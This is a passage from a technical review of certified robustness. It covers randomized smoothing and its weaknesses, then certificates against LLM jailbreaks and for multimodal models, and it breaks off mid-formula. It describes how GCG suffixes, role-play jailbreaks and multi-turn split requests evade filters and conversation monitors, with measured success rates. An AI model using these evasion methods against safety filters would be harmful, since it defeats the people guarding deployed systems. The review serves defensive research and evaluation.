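All these certificates are true. Each one covers the inputs near the image the classifier received, and those inputs all get the same label, but that label is wrong. The original photograph is too far from that image to be among them.

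Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this follows from what a certificate measures. The radius is a distance within which every input gets the same label, though researchers often describe it as a distance within which there are no adversarial examples. If the received image is itself an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different label may be the harmless original. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label to 75% of noisy copies of any image. Smoothing would still certify every image at a radius of 0.67σ.

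Published figures for certified accuracy don't have this problem, because researchers know the right labels for their test images. The operator of a working classifier doesn't know the right labels for its inputs, so can't tell a certified right answer from a certified wrong one. The operator also can't rely on smaller radii to reveal attacked images. Attackers usually stop soon after the label changes, so their images might be expected to have smaller radii, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical support, and the CIFAR-10 results above show that an attacker can produce larger radii instead.

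Certificates can help attackers. If an image has a certified radius of 1, an attacker needn't search within that distance. Once an attack has succeeded, the attacker can also move the attacked image closer to the original, by up to the attacked image's own certified radius, without losing the misclassification. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, tested a search that uses this information against smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The median length of a successful change was 0.83 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.92 for the best older method, and 1.14 on ImageNet, compared with 2.05. The ImageNet figures may overstate the improvement, because the new method succeeded on only 63% of images and the older one on 82%, so the older method's median may include harder images.

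These attacks don't refute any individual certificate, as the same paper emphasises. It advises releasing only the label and withholding vote shares as well as certificates, since anyone who knows the vote share and σ can calculate the radius. This would make attacks harder, but certificates that are kept secret can't easily be used to reassure the public.

### Converting between distances

A radius also depends on the measure of distance. For a change δ to an input with d values, the ℓp length is

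(|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

This gives the straight-line distance for p = 2, and approaches the largest single change, ℓ∞, as p increases. A certificate of radius r in ℓp distance also guarantees a radius in ℓq distance, which Cullen and colleagues work out as

r if q < p, and r × d^(1/q − 1/p) if q > p.

For the photograph with an ℓ2 radius of 1.16, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 1.16/√150,528 = 1.16/388 = 0.003, the same figure as for the evenly spread change. Researchers often test classifiers against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Covering all such changes to this photograph would require an ℓ2 radius of 388 × 8/255 = 12.2, more than six times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03, because changing one colour value by nine grey levels exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

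Some attackers change only a few values, but by as much as they like. The ℓ0 distance counts how many values differ. Changing k values by up to 1 each can produce an ℓ2 distance of √k, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers any change to one colour value but not every change to two. A pixel has three colour values, so turning one black pixel white (a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73) is outside the certificate. Rotating a picture slightly can change most of its values at once, and Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates in these distances are unlikely to cover such changes.

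A certificate gives a much weaker guarantee against an attacker who switches to a different distance measure, and it may give none that matters in practice. Researchers have developed certificates for other measures, including the number of edits to a text, but each covers only its own measure.

### Rounding and random numbers

The certificates on attacked images were true, but a certificate can be false if the computer doesn't do what the theorem assumes. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited the rounding errors to change labels inside the computed radius. Smoothing also relies on properly random noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed that an attacker who tampers with the random number generator can make the reported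 robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81.

The rounding attack succeeded in up to 15% of cases against a neural network that reads handwritten digits, when the size of the change was computed with ordinary rounding. With a stricter measurement, success rates were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues found that attacks were still possible after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit for the radius is then safe to report.

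That repairs the certifier's arithmetic, but the network also rounds when it computes its scores. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that made no rounding errors itself. On three normally trained models, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the usual radii. He then altered the models' weights to make rounding errors larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered models, 24 of 9,549 certified test images had false certificates for the digit model, and 7.9% did for the CIFAR-10 model. Rounding is therefore a concern mainly for people who certify a model they downloaded from a stranger rather than one they trained themselves.

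Murray's repair calculates how much rounding could change the scores for any input within the radius, and issues a certificate only if the winning label would stay ahead despite that error as well. It rejected every certificate that his search had shown to be false and, except on CIFAR-10, few valid ones. He checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he tested is a separate, unverified Python program, so here too the proof does not cover the program.

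Another numerical problem with Lipschitz certificates is that a common way to estimate a layer's constant, the power method, approaches the true value from below. The radius is the lead divided by the constant, so stopping early makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend a method that approaches from above. They also describe how formally verifying one certifier uncovered exploitable flaws in the original code. In one demonstration, a network was reported as robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius where attacks could in fact change labels.

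The fix for random numbers is less settled. The tampered generator passed NIST's suggested randomness tests, which Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update for machine learning. They note that developers rarely check whether their noise follows the bell curve the theorem assumes.

### Whether it matters that the theorems held

None of these attacks violated a theorem, but the user still receives a false certificate when an attack exploits rounding or tampers with the noise.

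The reply is stronger for the images that Ghiasi and colleagues made, because those certificates were true. Suppose the operator of a classifier somehow knows that no attacker can change an image by more than 0.5. If a received image has a certified radius above 0.5, the original must lie within that radius. The classifier would have given the original the same label, so the attacker has not changed the label. The certificate therefore gives the protection people expect from it, apart from the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

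The certificate assumes that the attacker changes the image by at most 0.5, but nothing forces a real attacker to do so. Cryptographic models also limit the attacker, but usually to an amount of computation that no one can exceed in practice. A small radius is usually justified by attackers' wish to avoid notice, but Ghiasi and colleagues' pictures are evidence that much larger changes can also go unnoticed. This weakens the reason for caring about the theorem's perturbation set, although the theorem still holds.

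Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but fear that talk of "guarantees" will lead users to neglect other defences, and call the likely result security theatre. They infer this from how researchers present certificates and do not measure what users believe, so it is hard to know how large the effect is. They also write that the only reliable information a certification method currently provides is the absence of a certificate. That seems too strong, since they grant elsewhere that a certificate rules out label changes by an attacker who is known to stay within the radius.

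### Auditing with planted failures

Testing can still show whether a certificate is sound within its own threat model, and where it is weak. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) do this by planting mistakes. Before training, they choose a small share of the training images, mostly ones that are hard for a classifier, and replace each label with the most plausible wrong one. If the trained network repeats the wrong label, they know exactly where a mistake is, and they search for a small change to the image that restores the right label.

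A single label change within the certified radius would disprove a certificate, but one successful attack wouldn't disprove a developer's claim that a model withstands half of all attacks.

Jung and Szyller first audited defences without certificates, including adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. With 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels replaced, a standard attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. Under the same limit of 8/255, the audit restored the right label for 91% of the planted mistakes, exposing weak spots that the average figure had not shown.

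For the certified classifiers, the average radii in the same setting were:

| | Ordinary images | Planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing (ℓ2) | 0.449 | 0.061 |
| CROWN-IBP (ℓ∞) | 0.0459 | 0.0090 |

The audit never restored a label within a certified radius. Judging from the reported figures, for smoothing it searched around 234 planted mistakes in this run and 1,489 in a run with 5% of the labels replaced. The lack of any restored label is decent evidence that the software was sound. The certificates were also informative, because their radii shrank where the classifier's output was easy to change. For CROWN-IBP, about 4.6% of the planted images had a radius of zero, which means they had no guarantee.

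A planted mistake with a positive radius is still a certified wrong answer. Distrusting small radii would have worked fairly well for catching these mistakes, but it would not have caught the attacked CIFAR-10 images of 2020, whose radii were larger than normal. Jung and Szyller's audit could not have found those images either, because it keeps to each defence's own distance measure and limit.

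## Certificates against text jailbreaks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a colour value in an image by 0.003 but has to replace a token outright, so certificates for text count the tokens or characters that the attacker adds or changes. Changes to images are usually assumed to be small because the attacker wants to avoid notice. That reason hardly applies to jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the whole prompt and has no person to hide the changes from. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added text can even be longer than the harmful request.

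The first certificates targeted attacks like GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG automatically searches for a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens that, when added to a harmful request, gets a model to answer it.

### Erasing the end of a prompt

Erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to a set number d. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

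Suppose that d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request P. The version with 15 tokens removed is P itself. If the filter flags P, the method therefore flags the attacked prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are:

filter flags P ⟹ erase-and-check flags P + s, for every suffix s of at most d tokens.

This completes the proof, which uses no random sampling and makes no assumption about how the filter works. It also avoids the problem of certified mistakes in images, because the guarantee is centred on the original request rather than the input that arrives.

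The method is guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of harmful requests as the filter catches when the requests are bare. Kumar and colleagues measured this share on AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, used as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a smaller model that they trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 requests held back from its training. A filter with a true rate of about 97.5% could still get a perfect score on 120 requests, and the result applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

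The erasing improves detection under attack. Without it, a version of GCG adapted to attack the DistilBERT filter reduced the filter's detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

The price is more false alarms and more computing, since each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20, the method still passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. The cost grows much faster if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a received prompt of 20 tokens and d = 6, the number of shortened versions is:

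| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 105 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,459 |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues' check took 0.3 seconds per prompt with d = 2 and 28 seconds with d = 6, using the faster filter. In the suffix case, they also tested checking only a random 30% of the versions, which caught more than 90% of GCG prompts but removed the guarantee.

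### Voting over edited copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the finding that randomly changing a tenth of a GCG suffix's characters often made the attack fail. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge program classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the user gets a reply from the majority group.

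The theorem assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. If α is the chance that the changes defuse one copy, the chance of a harmless reply is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance that at least half of N tosses of a biased coin come up heads. With ten copies, and ties counted for the defence, it is 95% for α = 0.7 and 15% for α = 0.3. Voting therefore helps only if the changes defuse a typical copy. If they usually don't, more copies make things worse.

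To find α, suppose that the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and that each copy changes M of them. The chance that exactly i changes land in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) as the first factor, which must be a slip, because it would make α less than 1 in 10,000 for their own average prompt.) If k is larger than M, no copy has enough changed characters, so α is zero.

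This is a weaker kind of guarantee than erase-and-check's, which lets a defender decide in advance to cover all suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Here, the theorem covers only k-unstable suffixes, which are the ones the defence would disrupt, and a defender can't know whether an attacker's suffix is k-unstable until somebody tests it.

In tests, SmoothLLM worked well against GCG, the attack that inspired it. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, and Robey and colleagues reduced both rates to below 1% by using more than six copies of the prompt. They also tested PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. An adaptive version of GCG did no better than the original, although the researchers had to optimise it against an approximation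 of SmoothLLM.

The defence multiplies the computation needed for every reply by N and makes the model somewhat less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the success of GCG on Llama 2 declined smoothly instead of dropping to zero at some k. It roughly followed

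0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. The chance of defusing one copy is then at least 1 − ε times the chance that k changes land in the suffix.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop 95% of attacks and accepts ε = 0.05, for which the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and each copy changes 24 of them. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but the formula gives over 99% with two.

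That figure is too optimistic, because the curve averages over many suffixes while the theorem requires an ε for each one. Suppose that 95% of suffixes always fail after editing and 5% always survive. The average survival rate is still 0.05, but voting never stops the surviving 5%, however many copies it uses. An attacker who searches for such suffixes could succeed even more often. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and acknowledge that their curves may not carry over to attacks and models they did not test. Their assumption about ε is more realistic than the original and easier to check, but it makes the certificate depend on measurements of known attacks, which certificates were meant to avoid.

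### Bounds that assume nothing about the attack

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) returned to the approach used for images. Their smoothed filter scores many randomly altered copies of a request and flags the request if the average score is at least the threshold τ. They calculated how far an attacker who replaces any d tokens could lower that average.

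The calculation is a knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different weight and value. Here the items are the possible altered copies. The solution is the worst filter that would still produce the measured average, and it flags mainly the copies that become rare after the attack. This gives the best bound possible from the average alone.

The result is simple if the alteration hides each token with probability β. With probability β^d, it hides all d replaced tokens, and the filter then sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If the average score of the original request is p, it follows that

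average score after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main test. At that value, replacing one token could lower the guaranteed average to 0.1 even if p = 1, so with the majority threshold of 0.5 that image classifiers use, the certificate would not cover even one replaced token. They instead set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so 46 flagged copies in a million are enough to flag a request. At that threshold, covering two replaced tokens requires p to be at least 0.99005, and covering four requires at least 0.99995. The certificate cannot cover five, because 0.1⁵ is smaller than τ.

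They chose this threshold by calibrating the filter on harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary questions for chatbots. They caution that this calibration is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The threshold equals ln(100)/100,000, which is the 99% upper limit on the flag rate when a filter flags none of 100,000 copies, so they may have derived it this way. When they raised τ to 0.1 in a smaller comparison, the average certified radius fell to zero.

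A low threshold also requires a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million copies to certify each request. A working filter would need many copies too, because an attacked request at the edge of the radius might produce only one flag in about 22,000 copies.

On 50 AdvBench requests, a filter built from GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. The alteration here replaced tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that removing about three well-chosen tokens would on average make these requests harmless, after which a filter would be wrong to flag them. The small radius therefore reflects how poorly token counts measure changes in meaning, since a few words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a long story can leave a request's meaning intact.

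They also certified a filter against changes near the end of a prompt. They added padding at the end and altered everything after the first ten tokens with β = 0.25. For Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.41 replaced tokens within the altered region. This radius does not cover an arbitrary six-token suffix, and the paper's attack suffixes have 20 tokens.

Attacks put an upper bound on how robust a defence can be. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that has full knowledge of the defence. Under this attack, models still refused 62% to 68% of requests with SmoothLLM and 80% to 88% with the two token-level methods. The researchers don't regard these figures as evidence of real robustness, arguing that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a filter and that the randomness probably just kept the search from finding the right ones. There is still a wide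 gap between the attacks that the certificates rule out and the attacks that anyone has found.

### Two newer smoothing methods

Certified Semantic Smoothing appears to have much larger radii. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make many copies of a prompt, hiding a random part of the user's text in each but leaving the system's instructions and formatting intact. They give the model extra training to recognise harmful requests from partial text, then take a vote over its outputs on the copies. With 70% of the user's tokens visible in each copy, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

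The theorem behind this figure is wrong. Let ρ be the chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens, and let the lead be the winning label's share of the vote minus the other label's. According to the theorem, the label cannot change if

lead > 1 − 2ρ.

But the proof arrives at a stricter condition,

lead > 2 − 2ρ.

When the attacker changes one token and copies show 70% of the text, ρ is 0.3. The theorem requires a lead of 0.4, but the proof requires 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

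Suppose a classifier labels every copy of a request harmful unless the copy contains one particular word. Its lead on the original request is 1, so the theorem would certify that label. But if an attacker replaces one token with that word, the word appears in 70% of the copies and the label flips, so the theorem's condition is not the right one.

Under the proof's condition, the method certifies nothing when copies show half or more of the text. If they show only 10%, it could certify a radius of at most six tokens, but Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. Showing only 10% also halves the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 34%. Their figures exceed even what the incorrect theorem allows, because with 100,000 copies and 70% of the text visible, sampling error would limit the radius to seven tokens.

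The problem here is an error in the proof, as with the original proof for OAEP, rather than an attack outside the threat model. The measured attack success rates don't depend on the proof. On Llama-3-8B, Cheng and colleagues reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that of TAP, which uses another language model to write its prompts, from 68.9% to 0.8%. The method may be a good defence, but the evidence for that comes from tests rather than the proof.

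*CluCERT* (2025) tries to make the vote more decisive in a different way. It masks words, fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and converts each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups similar copies and counts only the votes from the largest group. Discarding the outliers can raise the winning share and therefore the certified radius. However, an attacker who changes the prompt may also change which group is largest, so a sound certificate must bound the effect on both the grouping and the votes.

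### An audit with public jailbreaks

Most known jailbreaks work without a strange suffix. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 34 methods, of which 23 shape the prompt as a whole, 8 work only on individual tokens, and 3 do both. Many of the 23 produce semantic jailbreaks, fluent texts that work through their meaning, such as a role-play or an invented scenario. These texts contain no separate attack string to remove, and a few spelling mistakes don't change their meaning.

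In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences against semantic jailbreaks. They stated the assumption each defence relies on and, before looking at the results, predicted what the data would look like if semantic jailbreaks violated it. They then ran 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. With a separate set of multi-turn conversations and several settings for some defences, this produced 13,800 records.

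The tests covered six defences. Besides SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, they included three that have no theorem about jailbreaks. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks some of the words, has the model fill them in, and votes over the results. Semantic Smoothing votes over paraphrases and similar rewrites. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The sixth defence monitors a conversation over several turns.

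| Defence | Prediction | Attacks that succeeded (mean of six models) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | four models refused everything; Phi-4 24%, Granite 56% |
| SmoothLLM | α near zero; success at or above the undefended rate | 15.2% | Phi-4 rose to 38%, Granite fell to 49% |
| Erase-and-check | same success at every depth; versions of a prompt all safe or all unsafe | 13.2% | both predictions held exactly |
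| Self-Denoised Smoothing | filling in the gaps restores the attack | 10.7% | Granite fell to 28%, Phi-4 rose to 36% |
| Semantic Smoothing | rewrites keep the harmful meaning | 16.0% | Phi-4 rose to 32%, Granite to 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | almost no detections at any threshold | 11.5% | no perplexity detections in 3,000 records |
| Conversation monitor | few or late alarms | 42.1% (four-turn attacks) | alarms in 12% of successful attacks |

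The results for erase-and-check fit its theorem. Deleting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of a prompt made no difference, even though the 50% deletion removed 198 tokens on average. The theorem applies only if one of the shortened versions is a bare request that the filter recognises, and a role-play that starts in the first sentence has no such version. The perplexity result was also expected, since the method's inventors had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

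The evidence that defences do harm is weaker. Pratap and colleagues stress that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and single-turn defence had a higher attack success rate than the undefended model. But seven of these involve models that refused everything when undefended, so their rates could only rise or stay at zero. Five of the 11 are for erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, which can block a request but cannot make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Those increases, of up to 11 percentage points, must come from differences between runs or from how the audit applied the defences. This also casts doubt on the most striking result, Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM, which has a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for the 30 comparisons.

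The audit also scored erase-and-check oddly. In 283 of 1,800 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues list 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the defence should have blocked all 91, because it blocks a prompt when the filter flags even one version. The mean attack success rate would then be about 8% instead of 13.2%.

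The monitor is meant for attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Its inventors described how it inspects the conversation after each turn but not how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule of their own. Each turn i gets a score ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than of a normal conversation. The monitor keeps a running total

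Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule detects a change about as fast as any rule can in the worst case. The scores have to average below zero before the attack begins and above zero afterwards.

Splitting the request keeps the later scores from rising. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. Pratap and colleagues count the monitor's 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations as false, but those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, in which case the alarms were justified. The monitor's inventors had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The audit can't show how much of the difference comes from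 the attacks and how much from the added rule.

The audit did not measure how often the defences block harmless requests, apart from the monitor's alarms. An automated classifier judged the replies, and three people checked a subset. The attackers also did not know which defence they faced, and an attacker who did could succeed much more often. Chen and colleagues measured this difference for a perplexity filter protecting Llama-3-8B. The model refused every request when their attack did not account for the filter, and none when they optimised the attack against it.

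## Certificates for models that read images and text

Attackers can alter the image as well as the text given to a model that reads both. Most published certificates for such models cover changes to the image and assume that the text stays the same, partly because images are easier to smooth. An image can remain recognisable with noise added to every colour value, but random changes to words soon make a sentence unintelligible.

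### Guarantees for the picture alone

Smoothing takes a vote, so it needs a short list of possible answers, but a multimodal model writes free text and rarely gives the same reply word for word to two noisy copies of a picture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second language model, called an oracle, to label each reply harmful or harmless. The method sends the model many noisy copies of the picture, always with the same text, and counts the oracle's labels. If the lower bound q on the share of harmless labels is above one half, the majority stays harmless for every change to the picture up to the usual length of σΦ⁻¹(q).

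The oracle makes mistakes, and the proof has to allow for them. Seferis and colleagues assume that its error rate e is below one half, and that it mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one exactly as often as the reverse. If p is the true share of harmless replies, the share it labels harmless is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

Whenever q is above one half, this p is at least as large as q. For example, if e is 0.1 and q is 0.8, p is 0.875. Mistakes of this kind can only make the radius smaller, so the operator doesn't need to know e.

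The proof depends on the oracle being equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful replies. Suppose an oracle recognises every harmless reply but also labels 20% of harmful ones as harmless. If only 40% of the replies are harmless, it labels 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% of them harmless. With enough copies, the method would then certify that most replies are harmless when most are harmful.

Even with a perfect oracle, the certificate covers the vote, not any single reply. Nearly half of the replies could be harmful somewhere within the radius, so an operator who forwards the reply to one copy has no guarantee that it is harmless. The operator could forward a reply that the oracle labelled harmless, but that reply could still be harmful if the oracle mislabelled it.

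Seferis and colleagues tried the method on LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. They used harmful requests from an earlier study, in which attackers altered an unrelated picture until the model complied. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the average radius was similar to those of ordinary image classifiers. One of the four requests they plot individually got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy copies, and smoothing can only stabilize a refusal that the model usually gives.

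They also worked out how much of the radius survives with fewer copies. With n copies, the average radius is roughly a share

1 − 1.64z/√n

of what unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 at their confidence level. By this formula, 100 copies should give 49% of the radius that 10,000 give, and they measured about half. Certifying with 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four GPUs, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. That is fast enough for some practical uses.

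Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify an earlier stage of the process. A multimodal model first uses an encoder to turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then writes its answer from them. Xia and colleagues average the features over many noisy copies and limit how far an attacker can turn the result. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the original picture, and let S = (1 + s)/2. After a change of length ε, the similarity to the original features is still at least

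2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If σ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, a change of length 0.485 could reduce the similarity to 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees.

This bound leads to a certificate for systems that choose the label or caption whose features best match the picture's. It does not guarantee anything about a written answer, because a language model may refuse a request when it receives one set of features and comply when it receives another only a few degrees away. The relevant evidence for written answers is a test in which Xia and colleagues attacked complete multimodal models and found that their method substantially improved performance under attack.

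In *CeTAD*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify a distance between a malicious reply and the intended one, rather than a label. The distance is a new measure designed to capture differences that cosine similarity overlooks, and they use smoothing to derive guarantees from it. Part of their defence adds noise to the model's internal features, which is meant to cover changes to both the picture's pixels and its structure. The framework addresses only jailbreaks in pictures. The bound's usefulness depends on how well the distance tracks harm, since a reply could closely resemble the intended one and still contain a dangerous sentence. A radius measured in the internal features also has to be converted to pixels before anyone can compare it with an attack on a picture.

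*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* certifies predictions against changes in shape, size or style instead of changes measured by pixel distance. It constructs these changes with the help of text prompts. The method is meant for ordinary variation in real images, not for jailbreaks.

### Counting changes in both inputs

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, let the attacker change both inputs. Their method keeps a few randomly chosen elements of each input, such as video frames and pieces of audio, has the model label what is left, and repeats this to take a vote. An attack can affect only the samples that include a changed element. If ρ is the chance that a sample includes none, the label cannot change through modified elements as long as

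lead ≥ 2 − 2ρ,

apart from a small rounding correction, where the lead is the winning label's share of the vote minus the runner-up's. This is the same condition that the proof of Certified Semantic Smoothing arrived at, but here the theorem states it correctly. The chance ρ is the product of one factor for each input, so changes to one input use up some of the room for changes to the other.

Wang and colleagues tested this on recognising emotions from video clips. Each clip had 108 picture frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample kept 5 picture frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes 8 frames of each kind, ρ is 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.61, so the lead must be at least 0.78. At this budget, they certified the right answer for more than 40% of clips, while an older method that pools both kinds of frame before sampling certified none. At 10 frames of each kind, the lead must be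 at least 0.93. Even a unanimous vote of 100 samples cannot establish a lead that large, and the certified accuracy was zero.

They also tested the method on finding the road in camera and depth images, but not on jailbreaks. The method's budget counts changed elements and ignores the size of each change. An attacker who changes every pixel by one grey level therefore exceeds any useful budget, although image smoothing handles this kind of change well. For a picture with a caption, it would be more natural to measure the picture's change by length and count the caption's changes in tokens.

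### Why two separate certificates do not make one

Certifying the image and the text separately does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who changes both, because each certificate assumes that the other input stays the same. For example, a filter might label a certain meme unsafe unless both its image and its caption have been altered. Changing only one of them never affects the label, so each certificate could have an unlimited radius. An attacker could still get the meme labeled safe by making a tiny change to each, and both certificates would remain true.

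*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists when a filter adds independent noise to each input. The argument uses the likelihood ratio γ of a noisy copy, which is the probability that the attacked input produces that copy divided by the probability that the original does. As in Chen and colleagues' knapsack calculation, the worst filter flags the copies that become rarer after the attack, which are those with the lowest ratios. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result from 1933, guarantees that no other filter with the same vote before the attack loses more of it.

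Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio for a picture and text together is the product of their separate ratios, γ₁ for the text and γ₂ for the picture. In Delattre and colleagues' counterexample, the noisy text takes one of two forms. Form a is equally likely before and after the attack, so γ₁ = 1, while form b is M times as likely afterwards. For the picture, only the position u along the direction of the attacker's change matters. If that change has length r and σ is 1, the worst filter flags a copy when

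log γ₁ + ru − r²/2 ≤ log t

for some limit t. Take r = 1 and M = 20, whose natural logarithm is 3.0. If the filter flags copies with text a up to u = c, it flags those with text b only up to u = c − 3. The cutoff for the picture therefore depends on the text. Two separate certificates would use one fixed cutoff for the text and another for the picture, and no choice of the two reproduces this filter. They can miss the worst case, and an attack that stays within both separate radii may still succeed.

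### The joint certificate

Delattre and colleagues therefore analyse both inputs at once. Their smoothed filter makes noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise to the picture and, with probability β, replacing each token at the end of the text with a random one. It calls the input unsafe if the share of flagged copies is above a threshold τ. An attacker with budget (d, ε) can add up to d tokens to the end of the text and also change the picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

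The calculation is easiest to follow if the noise hides tokens instead of replacing them. As in the text-only case, the added tokens then have no effect in a share h = β^d of the copies, so only the picture matters in those copies. The worst filter flags none of the other copies after the attack.

Suppose the filter flagged a share p of the original's copies. In the worst case it flagged all the copies that the attacker can now spoil, which leaves a flagged share of (p − 1 + h)/h among the rest. Applying the usual image formula to these gives

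share after the attack ≥ h × Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + h)/h) − ε/σ).

With β = 0.25 and three added tokens, h is 1/64. If p is 99.5% and the attacker leaves the picture unchanged, at least 1.06% of copies are still flagged after the attack. With σ = 1, if the attacker also changes the picture by a length of 1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.46%.

Separate bounds can be validly combined if both refer to the same filter with noise on both inputs. This involves calculating the lowest share after the change to the text, then applying the image formula to that share. In this example, the method guarantees only 0.05%, about a tenth of what the joint formula gives. The joint theorem has the advantage of finding the exact worst case for a given p.

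Random replacement produces more than two different text ratios, so the full theorem adds up over all noisy texts z. Let P(z) and P′(z) be the probabilities of z before and after the attack. The first step is to find the limit t for which

Σ P(z) Φ(k(z)) = p, where k(z) = ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε)(log t − log γ₁(z)).

The guaranteed share after the attack is then

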